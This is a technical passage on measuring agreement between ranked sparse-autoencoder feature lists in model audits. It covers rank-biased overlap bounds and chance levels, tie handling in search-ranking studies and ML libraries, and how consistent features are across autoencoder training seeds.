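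- **Extrapolated estimate.** Agreement stays at its last observed value, 5/6. This adds 0.833 × 0.262 = 0.218, for a total of 0.703.

The lower bound has a closed form. If the lists share m features at depth k, it is

RBO_min = partial sum + m · ((1 − p)/p) · [ln(1/(1 − p)) − (p + p²/2 + … + pᵏ/k)]

Applying the same steps to shorter prefixes of the two lists shows how the bounds behave as the cutoff moves down:

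| Cutoff k | Agreement | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.527 | 0.672 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.581 | 0.692 | 0.758 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.619 | 0.703 | 0.747 |

The bounds never widen, but the estimate rises from 0 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.7. An estimate from a short list can still depend on where the list happens to be cut off, and readers can see this only if the auditor also reports the bounds.

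The residual, the gap between the bounds, depends on p, the length of the lists and the number of features they share, but not on the order of the features. In the example that opens the first section, where two 20-feature lists share 12 features, the residual is 0.06 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99 it is 0.66, so the lists constrain RBO only loosely. Tied features add uncertainty.

### Persistence is a gradual cutoff

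RBO has no fixed k, but p does a similar job. The imagined reader stops after 1/(1 − p) ranks on average, which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. The share of the total weight that the first D ranks carry follows from the formula. Agreement at depth d is an average over d ranks, so each of them receives 1/d of that depth's weight. Adding up the shares of the first D ranks over all depths gives

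W(D) = 1 − pᴰ + D · ((1 − p)/p) · [pᴰ⁺¹/(D + 1) + pᴰ⁺²/(D + 2) + …]

The second term is there because the top ranks also count towards agreement at greater depths.

| Persistence p | Average stopping depth | Weight of ranks 1–10 | Weight of ranks 1–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 86% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 42% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 27% | 67% |

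Ranks up to the average stopping depth carry about 85 percent of the weight for every p in the table. Choosing p = 0.9 is therefore much like choosing a top-ten cutoff, except that ranks below ten still carry some weight.

Because RBO reduces the weight of lower ranks gradually, a feature that slips from 10th to 11th place barely changes the score. But RBO can still miss large differences in important features further down the list. Suppose the feature for concealing information from the earlier example ranks 40th in one model and 4,000th in the other, and all other features keep the same order. RBO is 0.9997 at p = 0.9 and 0.993 at p = 0.99, and most readers would take even the lower value to mean the rankings are nearly identical.

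Like the choice of k, the choice of p can determine which of two pairs of models is rated more similar. In the earlier example, models A and B shared 2 of their top 10 features and 40 of their top 50, while C and D had an agreement of 0.6 at both depths. Suppose that agreement between A and B is 0.2 at every depth up to 10, that shared features then accumulate evenly up to depth 50, and that agreement stays at 0.8 beyond that. If C and D have an agreement of 0.6 at every depth, their RBO is 0.6 for every p. The RBO for A and B is 0.31 at p = 0.9, 0.44 at p = 0.95, 0.61 at p = 0.98 and 0.69 at p = 0.99, so A and B become the more similar pair just below p = 0.98.

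Software can set p without the auditor noticing. PyTerrier, a Python toolkit for search experiments, uses a default of p = 0.99, according to its documentation, *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*. An early release also ignored the value the user set, a bug that version 0.3.1 fixed. Two auditors who report "RBO" for the same lists may therefore have used very different effective cutoffs.

### Agreement below the cutoff

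The extrapolated estimate assumes that agreement stays constant below the visible part of the lists. Yordanov's bachelor's thesis, *On the Extrapolation of Rank-Biased Overlap and the Assumption of Constant Agreement* (2024), tested this assumption on 5,000 pairs of simulated rankings of the same 2,000 items. Yordanov computed RBO from the complete rankings, hid everything below a cutoff of at most 45, and measured how far the estimate was from the true value.

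The estimate was usually close. At p = 0.95, its average error was 0.012 when the shorter list had at most 15 items, 0.007 for 16 to 30 items and 0.0025 for more than 30. The largest error in the first group was 0.11. At p = 0.8, the average errors were smaller, but the largest error was 0.22 because some of those lists had as few as three items.

Yordanov also tried three ways of predicting the hidden agreement, but none was more accurate on average than holding it constant. The first method carried forward the assumed agreement from the previous depth, and the other two fitted a curve to the visible values and extended it. For lists of 16 to 30 items at p = 0.95, the average errors were 0.0075 for the first method, and 0.096 and 0.038 for the two curves. The more flexible curve did better in some cases where the visible trend continued below the cutoff, but in others it fitted a trend that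 soon stopped.

These results support the estimate more than its assumption that agreement is constant. The assumption failed because both rankings contained the same items, so agreement had to reach 1 by depth 2,000. The errors stayed small because the weights at those depths are tiny. Yordanov regards rankings with identical items as unrealistic for search engines, but two models read through one dictionary produce such rankings. The simulation is less realistic for audits, however, in that its rankings have no block of generic features at the top.

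Such a block would break the assumption. If two models share their ten most active features in the same order because these track punctuation and chat format, the estimate from their top-ten lists is 1 for every p. If the models have almost nothing in common below rank ten, the true value is close to the weight of the first ten ranks, which is 0.86 at p = 0.9, 0.67 at p = 0.95 and 0.27 at p = 0.99. The estimate can also be too low when fine-tuning reorders the strongest features but leaves the broader set intact. The estimate for A and B from their top ten alone would be 0.2 for every p, although their RBO at p = 0.99 is 0.69.

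An auditor with access to both models rarely needs to extrapolate. Unlike a search engine, which returns only part of its ranking, the auditor's software has scored every feature in the dictionary and can extend the lists to any depth. Extrapolation matters mainly to readers of a published audit that gives only the top k.

Knowing the pool gives such readers some extra information. *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains* (Kriebel, 2024), another bachelor's thesis, derives two variants of RBO that use it. One is for rankings that share all their items but have no known end. By depth d, it closes a fraction (d − k)/d of the gap between the last observed agreement and 1, so half the gap is gone at depth 2k. That is very optimistic for a dictionary with tens of thousands of features. The other is for a pool of known size n. It stops the sum at depth n, rescales the weights to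 add up to 1, and spreads the missing agreement evenly over the unseen depths.

Kriebel compared both variants with standard RBO on 10,000 simulated pairs drawn from 1,000 items. On average, the finite variant differed from standard RBO by 0.0015 at p = 0.8 and by 0.05 at p = 0.95. It was never higher than standard RBO, which seems odd given that the method lets agreement grow, but this is probably because the simulated lists had unequal lengths. Standard RBO gives the shorter list credit for items it would probably have shared, while Kriebel's formula gives almost none. When the lists are equally long and the shared pool is large, the same formula gives a value about as high as the standard estimate or higher.

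### How much RBO chance produces

Like overlap, RBO has to be judged against the value that two unrelated rankings would reach. For Kendall's τ on its usual scale from −1 to 1, that value is 0. Corsi and Urbano give the example of a τ of 0.17 with bounds of −0.05 and 0.39, which include 0, so the rankings might be unrelated. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, this value is unknown for RBO, which makes its bounds and residuals hard to interpret. They call for research on it, especially for finite rankings of the same items.

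The following derivation for a shared pool of n features is not from their paper, but it takes only a few lines. As with overlap, the expected agreement of two unrelated orders at depth d is d/n, which reaches 1 at depth n. RBO averages agreement over the reader's stopping depth, so its expected value is the average stopping depth divided by n. Allowing for the fact that agreement can't exceed 1, the exact result is

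chance level = (1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p)) ≈ 1 / (n(1 − p))

The approximation holds when pⁿ is negligible. It replaces the k in k/n, the value for plain overlap, with 1/(1 − p), as expected for a gradual cutoff.

| Pool size n | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 6,400 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 | 0.016 |
| 65,536 | 0.00015 | 0.00031 | 0.0015 |

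Chance agreement between rankings is negligible for a full dictionary but can be substantial for a filtered one. If 200 features remain after filtering, unrelated rankings would have an RBO of about 0.43 at p = 0.99, so an observed RBO of 0.6 is not far above chance. Rescaling it as Kuncheva rescaled overlap, so that chance agreement scores 0 and identical rankings score 1, gives 0.29. At p = 0.9, an RBO of 0.6 rescales to 0.58.

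The table applies to complete rankings. The extrapolated estimate from two top-k lists has a lower chance level, (1 − pᵏ)/(n(1 − p)), because it assumes that agreement stays the same beyond depth k. For unrelated rankings, expected agreement is k/n at that depth and would keep rising further down the complete rankings. With lists of 20 from a pool of 200 and p = 0.99, the chance level is 0.09, compared with 0.43 for complete rankings. An auditor who compares an estimate from short lists with the chance level for complete rankings could wrongly conclude that two models agree less than unrelated ones.

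Both formulas also assume that every order is equally likely. Generic features violate this assumption, and the effect is even larger for RBO than for overlap because RBO gives the top ranks the most weight. Suppose the same 25 generic features fill the first 25 places in every model, in unrelated orders, and the other features in a dictionary of 65,536 follow at random. Two unrelated models would then have an expected RBO of about 0.35 at p = 0.9, more than two thousand times the 0.00015 in the table. For audits that rank by raw activation, the formula therefore gives a minimum baseline, and a measured baseline would be more realistic.

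### Weighted distances over the whole ranking

An auditor who has all the scores can also compare complete rankings and give more weight to some differences than to others. Kendall's distance normally adds 1 for each pair of items that the two rankings put in opposite order. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) extends it so that the amount added depends on the importance of the two items, the positions they moved through, and how different the items are from each other.

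To account for position, Kumar and Vassilvitskii assign a weight to every swap of neighbouring places. Suppose a swap between places 1 and 2 has weight 1, and a swap between places 2 and 3 has weight 0.5. If the order a b c becomes b c a, item a has moved two places at an average weight of 0.75, b one place at 1, and c one place at 0.5. The pairs a–b and a–c are now in opposite order. Each adds the product of its two items' average weights, so the distance is 0.75 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125, compared with 2 in the unweighted count. Giving all swaps below place k a weight of zero imitates a top-k cutoff, as Kumar and Vassilvitskii did for k = 5 in one experiment.

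The similarity weights could address the near-duplicate features that lower overlap in large dictionaries. If two features have almost the same direction, the auditor can make a swap between them add almost nothing to the distance. The importance weights seem suited to an audit focused mainly on safety-relevant features, but moving one feature barely changes a sum over all pairs. When the feature for concealing information falls from 40th to 4,000th place, it changes order with 3,960 others. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, so this is fewer than two pairs in a million. Even if the auditor makes this feature a thousand times as important as any other, the distance rises by only about 0.2 percent of its maximum.

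These distances need a rank for every item in both rankings. With truncated lists, the auditor would have to make up ranks for the missing features, which brings back the assumption behind Fagin's position ℓ. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) notes that no weighted correlation of this kind can compare lists that share only some items.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii's distance also has no rule for ties, which they broke arbitrarily in their experiments. This is a serious problem for feature rankings because most of the dictionary may be tied at zero. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) defines an index that uses the scores directly. For each pair of items, it multiplies the sign of the score difference in one ranking by the sign in the other. The product is 1 for the same order, −1 for opposite orders and 0 if either ranking has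 a tie. The weighted sum of these products, divided by a factor that accounts for ties, lies between −1 and 1. The index still requires scores for the same set of items in both rankings, and the auditor must assign each item an importance before weighting the pairs, for instance by using the base model's ranks.

Vigna added weights to τ because the unweighted version was misleading on the four million pages of the English Wikipedia. The 20 pages with the most incoming links are nearly the same as the 20 that rank highest on PageRank, a score that gives more credit to links from important pages, but τ between the two complete rankings was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links it was 0.31, so noise at the bottom pulled the total down. Unweighted τ also overstated agreement. Two other scores, closeness and harmonic centrality, had a τ of 0.92, the highest of any pair, yet their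 top 20 lists had no pages in common. One list began with the United States and the United Kingdom, and the other with a rural district in Iran. Removing the cutoff therefore doesn't eliminate false agreement or false disagreement, because a measure over the whole ranking can hide similarities and differences at the top.

Vigna also warns against weights that shrink geometrically, as in RBO. Vigna considers them suitable for very short lists, or when only the first few items matter, but thinks they would make a correlation index useless for distinguishing between large rankings.

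Rank-biased alignment is a newer measure that keeps the geometric weights and works on truncated lists. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, provide software for it alongside RBO. If a shared item has rank r in one list and s in the other, it adds

(1 − p) · p^((r + s)/2 − 1)

to the score, so it counts as if it were at the average of its two ranks in both lists. In RBO, a shared item starts to count only at the deeper of its two ranks. A feature that ranks first in one model and ninth in the other thus counts as a shared ninth place in RBO and as a shared fifth place in rank-biased alignment, which is more lenient towards features that changed places but remained near the top.

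This leniency makes the result less certain when the lists are short. Moffat and colleagues compute the upper bound by appending each list's unmatched items to the other list and assuming perfect alignment from there on. For the lists f a d c b g and a f d g c e with p = 0.8, the score is 0.66 and the upper bound is 0.99. The residual is 0.33, compared with 0.13 for RBO on the same lists, mainly because the items already matched add nothing more to the alignment score at greater depths.

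## Experiments on search rankings: ties and unseen items

RBO and its bounds assume that every list is strictly ordered, but items in real rankings often have the same score. Corsi and Urbano counted such ties in the TREC Web track, a yearly exercise in which research groups ran their search systems on the same 50 queries. On average across the 2009 to 2014 editions, 72 percent of the result lists contained ties, and 26 percent of the documents were tied, with 12.5 documents in each tied group.

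Feature rankings probably contain more ties than that. On any one input, most features in a dictionary score exactly zero, and some ranking scores allow few distinct values. For example, if an auditor ranks features by the share of 44 prompts on which they activate, only 44 nonzero scores are possible, so 1,000 active features would average about 23 per possible score.

### Two meanings of a tie

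A tie can mean that two items really are equal, as when two runners with the same time both come second and the next runner comes fourth. It can also mean that one item belongs ahead of the other, but rounding or noise hides which. Webber and colleagues assumed the first meaning when they briefly extended RBO to ties, while statisticians have usually assumed the second.

Ties between features can have both meanings. Inactive features are equal in that they add nothing to an autoencoder's reconstruction. But a TopK encoder computes a value for every feature before it sets the unselected ones to zero, so the tie also hides an order. If two features each activate on 12 of 44 prompts, their true rates almost certainly differ, and more prompts would eventually separate them.

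Corsi and Urbano develop three variants of RBO: w, a and b. All three keep the weights of ordinary RBO and change only how agreement is calculated at each depth.

Variant w treats tied items as equal. Every item in a tied group gets the group's top rank, so the first d places can hold more than d items. If S(d) and T(d) are the sets of items with rank d or better, the agreement is

A_w(d) = 2 · |S(d) ∩ T(d)| / (|S(d)| + |T(d)|)

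Variant a treats the order as unknown and averages the agreement over every way of breaking the ties. Listing all these orders would take far too long, because their number grows factorially, but a shortcut gives the same answer. Suppose a tied group occupies ranks t to u. In a random order, each of its items is equally likely to land on any of these u − t + 1 ranks. If the depth d falls inside the group, d − t + 1 of the ranks lie within the first d places, so each item counts as the fraction

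c(d) = (d − t + 1) / (u − t + 1)

An item counts as 0 if its whole group lies below d, and as 1 if its whole group lies at or above d. The ties in the two rankings break independently, so an item's chance of being in the first d places of both is the product of its two fractions. Adding up these products gives

A_a(d) = (1/d) · Σ c_S(d) · c_T(d)

Variant b has the same sum but a different divisor:

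A_b(d) = Σ c_S(d) · c_T(d) / (√Σ c_S(d)² · √Σ c_T(d)²)

Under variant a, a ranking with ties scores less than 1 even when compared with itself, because ties may be broken differently in the two copies. Variant b corrects for the information hidden by ties by dividing by the geometric mean of the two rankings' agreements with themselves, so identical rankings always score 1.

With ties added in square brackets, the six-item lists from the RBO example become f a [d c b] g and [a f d] [g c] e. In the first list, d, c and b share ranks 3 to 5. Two of those ranks are within depth 4, so each item counts as 2/3. In the second list, g and c share ranks 4 and 5, so each counts as 1/2. Items f and a add 1 each, d adds 2/3 × 1, and c adds 2/3 × 1/2. The total is 3, so the agreement at depth 4 under variant a is 3/4.

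| Variant | Agreement at depth 4 | Estimated RBO at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| a | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| b | 0.88 | 0.79 |

### How much the treatment of ties matters

Many researchers break the ties and then apply ordinary RBO. In their first study, Corsi and Urbano measured how much the resulting scores differ from those of the three variants. They paired systems from the same research group, which gave 255 pairs of systems. With 50 queries for each pair, this produced 12,750 pairs of result lists, of which 9,256 contained ties. The lists had 978 documents on average. For each pair of lists, they computed the three variants, and ordinary RBO with ties broken either at random or by document ID, a fixed label for each document.

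The treatment of ties changed scores by 0.02 or less on average. But it changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12 percent of comparisons, and by more than 0.1 in about 4 percent. Some scores differed by 1, the full length of the scale. The largest differences came mostly from lists in which nearly everything was tied, and ties near the top had the most effect.

Corsi and Urbano also generated 100,000 pairs of rankings of the same 1,000 items, added ties at random to each ranking, and cut the lists to between 10 and 100 items. About 54 percent of the items were tied. The treatment of ties changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 70 percent of comparisons.

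Breaking ties by document ID inflated the similarity. If two systems each give the same 50 documents a tied score, sorting by ID puts those documents in the same order on both lists. RBO counts that order as agreement, even though neither system's scores rank any of the 50 above another.

Lin and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, nevertheless recommend breaking ties by document ID. They studied a search engine that breaks ties by an internal number, which can change whenever someone rebuilds the index. They built five indexes for each document collection and found that the same query could return different rankings, although measures of search quality usually changed only in the fourth decimal place. Breaking ties by the collection's own IDs made the rankings repeatable, but simple queries took 18 to 26 percent longer. A fixed rule therefore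 helps reproduce a single ranking, but it adds agreement that neither system produced when two rankings are compared.

### Ties and unseen items together

Variant a gives an average, but the possible RBO values can vary widely around it. In their second study, Corsi and Urbano calculated the lowest and highest RBO that any order of the tied items could produce. To find the lowest, they used an algorithm that puts a shared item as deep as possible on one list and as high as possible on the other, which leaves the deep places on the second list free for other shared items. To find the highest, they used one that moves down the lists rank by rank and chooses items that complete a match as early as possible. They did not prove that the algorithms always succeed, but they checked them against every possible order on 100,000 synthetic pairs.

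The six-item example allows 72 pairs of orders. Its RBO at p = 0.8 depends on which sources of uncertainty the calculation includes:

| Source of uncertainty | Lowest RBO | Highest RBO | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen items, with ties averaged | 0.604 | 0.732 | 0.128 |
| Ties, with agreement held constant below the cutoff | 0.555 | 0.929 | 0.374 |
| Both | 0.471 | 0.973 | 0.502 |

With both sources included, the two rankings could be nearly identical or agree less than half the time, although the first row alone makes the score look fairly precise.

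Corsi and Urbano then measured average residuals on 100,000 synthetic pairs:

| Length of the shorter list | Persistence p | Unseen items | Ties | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 25 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| At most 25 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| More than 50 | 0.80 | below 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| More than 50 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Longer lists nearly eliminate the uncertainty from unseen items but do little to reduce the uncertainty from ties. A lower p also reduces the weight of unseen items, but it puts more weight on ties near the top. An auditor who publishes 20 features per model and reports RBO at p = 0.95 is using the settings in the worst row of the table.

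On the TREC lists, which were much longer, unseen items added almost nothing to the residual, while ties left an average residual of 0.04 and a maximum of 1. Ties could therefore affect a decision. For example, one research group wanted to know whether a faster version of its search system returned nearly the same results as the original. Suppose the group had required an RBO of at least 0.99, counting unseen items as mismatches. Of the 50 queries, 44 pass if ties are averaged, but 37 pass if ties are put in their least favourable order.

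The strict bound would probably have been too cautious here. Based on human judgments of the documents, search quality differed on only one of the 50 queries. So at least 12 of the 13 queries that failed the strict bound had lost no quality, although a ranking can change without becoming worse. Corsi and Urbano accept that bounds may lead to overly conservative decisions and suggest that future work seek something closer to a confidence interval.

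Chládek's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *A Probabilistic Account of the Uncertainty Due to Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, estimates how likely each RBO value between the bounds is. The method calculates the probability that each shared item starts to count at each possible depth. It then combines the items one by one and discards impossible combinations, such as three items that all complete their match at the same depth. On simulated lists of 6 to 29 items, the estimated distribution was on average within 0.002 of the true one, measured by how far probability would have to move along the RBO scale. The estimated range was always at least as wide as the true range. The test excluded pairs with more than 100,000 possible orders, so it did not cover feature rankings with thousands of features tied at zero. For those, an auditor could break the ties at random a few thousand times and look at the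 spread of scores.

### The case against variant b

In their first study, Corsi and Urbano recommended variant b for users who want to correct for information lost to ties. In their second, they strongly discouraged it when the order of tied items is unknown, because it tends to exaggerate similarity. In the six-item example, it gives 0.788, although the average over all orders is 0.688. Comparing the list [a f d] [g c] e with itself gives 1 under variant b, but if the ties are broken differently in each copy, the score can fall to 0.694. Variant b can even give a higher score than any order of the tied items would. For a [b c d] and a e [b c d], it gives 0.869, while the highest score from any order is 0.831.

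They make the same objection to the b version of Kendall's τ, which is the default in R, MATLAB and the Python library SciPy. Researchers who report τ seldom say which version they used.

This objection depends on what the ties mean, and the b version of τ can be more informative when the ties are between features at zero. Suppose two models activate the same 30 features, in the same order, out of a dictionary of 65,536. About 99.9 percent of all feature pairs are then tied at zero in both models. The a version of τ counts those pairs in its divisor and gives only 0.0009, although the rankings are identical. The b version leaves them out and gives 1. If the models instead activate 30 features each with none in common, the b version is close to 0, as it should be. An auditor therefore has a reason to use the b version if they regard inactive features as equal, but not if the ties come from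 ranking active features by a coarse score.

### Features tied at zero

Zeros also affect plain overlap, because a top-k function returns k features even when fewer than k are active. Suppose an auditor runs two models on one short input, reads both through the same dictionary of 65,536 features, and asks for the top 50. Each model activates 30 features, with none in common, so the function fills the last 20 places on each list with features that score zero. If it picks those with the lowest index in the dictionary, both lists will usually end with features 0 to 19. The lists then share 20 of their 50 features, all inactive, for an overlap of 40 percent.

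Correcting for chance does not help. Kuncheva's index for these lists is also 0.40, since it assumes that unrelated lists fill their places at random, and here a fixed rule filled them. The result depends almost entirely on how the auditor treats the zeros:

| Treatment of features at zero | Agreement at depth 50 |
|---|---|
| Lowest index first | 0.40 |
| Average over all orders (variant a) | 0.0005 |
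| Equal rank for all (variant w) | 1 |

Variant w gives 1 because all the inactive features share rank 31, so at depth 50 each list contains the whole dictionary. Its agreement is 0 through depth 30 and 1 from depth 31 on, so RBO equals p³⁰, which is 0.04 at p = 0.9 and 0.74 at p = 0.99. The score is right in the sense that both models leave 65,476 features inactive, but few auditors would want to count that as similarity.

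Filling the places at random causes the opposite error. If the two models activate the same 30 features, random filling gives an overlap of about 0.6 at k = 50, and 20 features would appear to differ. Ending each list at its last active feature avoids both errors.

Variant a works only if the software receives the whole group of zeros. Corsi and Urbano assume that the last item on a list is not tied with the first one below the cutoff. A top-50 list that ends partway through the zeros violates this assumption. Each list ends with the same 20 tied features, so the software returns an agreement of 0.40. At p = 0.99 the estimated RBO is then about 0.26, compared with about 0.001 for the complete rankings. The software by Moffat and colleagues also averages over all orders, and it accepts a ranking as a sequence of tied groups, so an auditor can enter all the inactive features as one final group.

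Audits that pool activations over many prompts usually avoid this problem because they have thousands of active features, far more than k. The risk is greatest for single tokens. If at most 64 features can be active on a token, a top-100 list for that token contains at least 36 arbitrary features. Filtering the pool carries a similar risk, since only a few of the remaining features may be active on the chosen prompts.

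When auditors rank features by change, features with no change fall between the increases and the decreases. If only 120 features became more active after fine-tuning, the top 200 will include 80 that did not.

### Ties among the most active features

A coarse score can produce ties at the top of a list, where RBO puts most of its weight. Suppose the 25 generic features from the earlier example, which fill the first 25 places in both models, all tie for first because they activate on all 44 prompts. If the auditor breaks the ties by feature index, the features appear in the same order on both lists and RBO at p = 0.9 is 0.98. The average over all possible orders is 0.35, and the minimum, when one list's order is the reverse of the other's, is 0.16.

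The auditor can often do better than averaging here, because a second score, such as mean activation, can order the 25 features by the models' behavior. A search researcher who has only the submitted scores can't do this.

### How common software orders ties

Whether these errors occur depends on how the sorting function handles ties, which varies between libraries. The top-k functions of JAX and TensorFlow, two machine-learning libraries, put the lower index first when two values are equal, which would produce the 40 percent overlap in the example. By default, the data-analysis library pandas also keeps the features that come first, but it can keep all ties instead, which may make the list longer than the user asked for.

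Other functions don't guarantee an order for tied values. According to PyTorch's documentation, the positions *torch.topk* returns for tied values may vary from one call to the next. An auditor could therefore run the same model twice, get the same scores, and still see two different top-50 lists. PyTorch's *torch.argsort* and its NumPy equivalent preserve the original order of equal values only if the user requests a stable sort.

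NVIDIA's *Top-K*, the documentation for a set of GPU routines, explains why sorting the list afterwards does not make the selection consistent when scores are tied. Take the scores 10, 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5, and keep three. The list must contain the 10 and two of the three 8s, but two runs may keep different 8s. Sorting reorders the chosen items but cannot restore the 8 that was left out. NVIDIA plans to break ties in favor of the lower index by default, but the routines currently offer only the faster mode, which does not guarantee which tied items it keeps.

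Small differences in code can also reverse the order of ties. NumPy's sorting function had no option for descending order before version 2.5, so users often sorted from low to high and reversed the result. Reversing a stable sort puts the highest index first among equal values. If an auditor built one list that way and the other with JAX, the two lists in the example would be filled from opposite ends of the dictionary. The overlap would fall from 40 percent to zero with no change in the models or their scores.

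A fixed index rule inflates similarity only when both models number their features the same way, as they do with a shared dictionary or a crosscoder. If each model has its own autoencoder, the features that fill the empty places match only by chance. Renumbering matched pairs so that both features have the same index makes the rule inflate similarity again.

### Differences between search data and feature rankings

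We can't use the 12 and 70 percent figures to forecast audit results. TREC lists run to nearly 1,000 documents, so the documents below the cutoff hardly matter, while a published audit may show 20 features. The TREC systems also chose from collections several orders of magnitude larger than their lists. Two systems could therefore return largely different documents, unlike two models read through one dictionary.

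The synthetic rankings are closer to feature lists in both respects, with short lists and a common pool of 1,000 items, but their ties occur at random places, independently in each ranking. The largest group of tied features is the block of zeros, which contains mostly the same features in both models. Breaking ties by a fixed index would therefore put more of the same tied items in the same order, so it could inflate similarity more than it did in the simulation. If the lists end before the zeros begin, the zeros have no effect.

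Auditors also have more control over ties than search researchers do. Corsi and Urbano describe ties as a property of the rankings that users cannot change. An auditor may be able to separate tied features by running more prompts, replacing a count with an average, or looking up the encoder's values before selection.

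## Controlled experiments on sparse autoencoders: seeds, active budgets and sparsity losses

The calculations so far covered how noise, ties and cutoffs affect the ranks of a fixed set of features. But retraining the autoencoder can produce different features. Some researchers have measured this disagreement by keeping the model fixed and varying only the autoencoder. Others have checked whether a difference between two models found with a crosscoder is real.

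### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features one to one across autoencoders, once by the cosine similarity of their encoder directions and once by that of their decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted two features as shared only if both pairings matched them and both similarities were at least 0.7.

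By this rule, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the same part of Llama 3 8B shared about 30 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42 percent.

Most pairs were either close matches or nearly unrelated, and the shared fraction hardly changed when each feature was matched to its nearest neighbour instead, so the one-to-one pairing does not explain these low figures. Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description picked out the activating texts 86.5 percent of the time. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters embedded in longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in any one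 of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Other experiments give very different baselines. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries on Pythia 70M at each of three active budgets. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries.

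| Experiment | Features in the dictionary | Condition for a match | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder, one other seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder, one other seed | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, GPT-2, budget 64 | 16,384 | Decoder only, average over 95 seeds | 75% |
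| Lim and colleagues, Pythia 70M, budget 64 | 8,192 | Decoder only, both other seeds | 64% |
| The same, budget 128 | 8,192 | Decoder only, both other seeds | 56% |
| The same, budget 256 | 8,192 | Decoder only, both other seeds | 3.4% |

All six rows use a threshold of 0.7, but the other conditions vary so much that the rows are more useful for showing the range of results than for ranking them. The trends within each study are easier to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary or the active budget grows and rises with longer training. Lim and colleagues found the same effect for the active budget. Part of the collapse at a budget of 256 comes from features that hardly ever activate, but even among the rest only about 16 percent were stable. That budget is extreme for a model whose activations have only 512 numbers each.

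The matches seem to be genuine. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, no pair reached 0.7. Features that matched in direction also activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at budgets of 64 and 128. Matching by direction and matching by activation therefore mostly agreed here, though they can disagree in theory.

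Paulo and Belrose kept the data in the same order for every seed, as did Lim and colleagues, who think this makes the dictionaries easier to match. Shared starting weights may have an even larger effect. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. An auditor who matches two of those dictionaries and compares the result with a baseline from different seeds could therefore overestimate how much the models agree.

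### How far training choices raise consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair the features of two dictionaries one to one and report the pairs' average absolute cosine similarity. They reached about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M.

This number is not comparable to a shared fraction of 30 or 42 percent. With an average of 0.80, every pair could score 0.80 and pass a threshold of 0.7, or a third of the pairs could be identical and the rest fall just below the threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by defining three separate measures: the average best similarity, the fraction of features above 0.7, and the stricter count of Paulo and Belrose.

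Still, the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83 percent) had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose and were trained on activations from a different part of the model. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the most consistent, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an auditor should expect from a dictionary someone else trained.

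Two studies disagree about which type of sparse autoencoder is most consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues compared seven types and found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK depended more on the seed than autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the older penalty on the sum of feature values, even at the same sparsity. The studies measured consistency differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, L1 autoencoders had many rarely active features that matched poorly, which lowered their average. An auditor would have to measure the baseline for the dictionary in use rather than infer it from the type of autoencoder.

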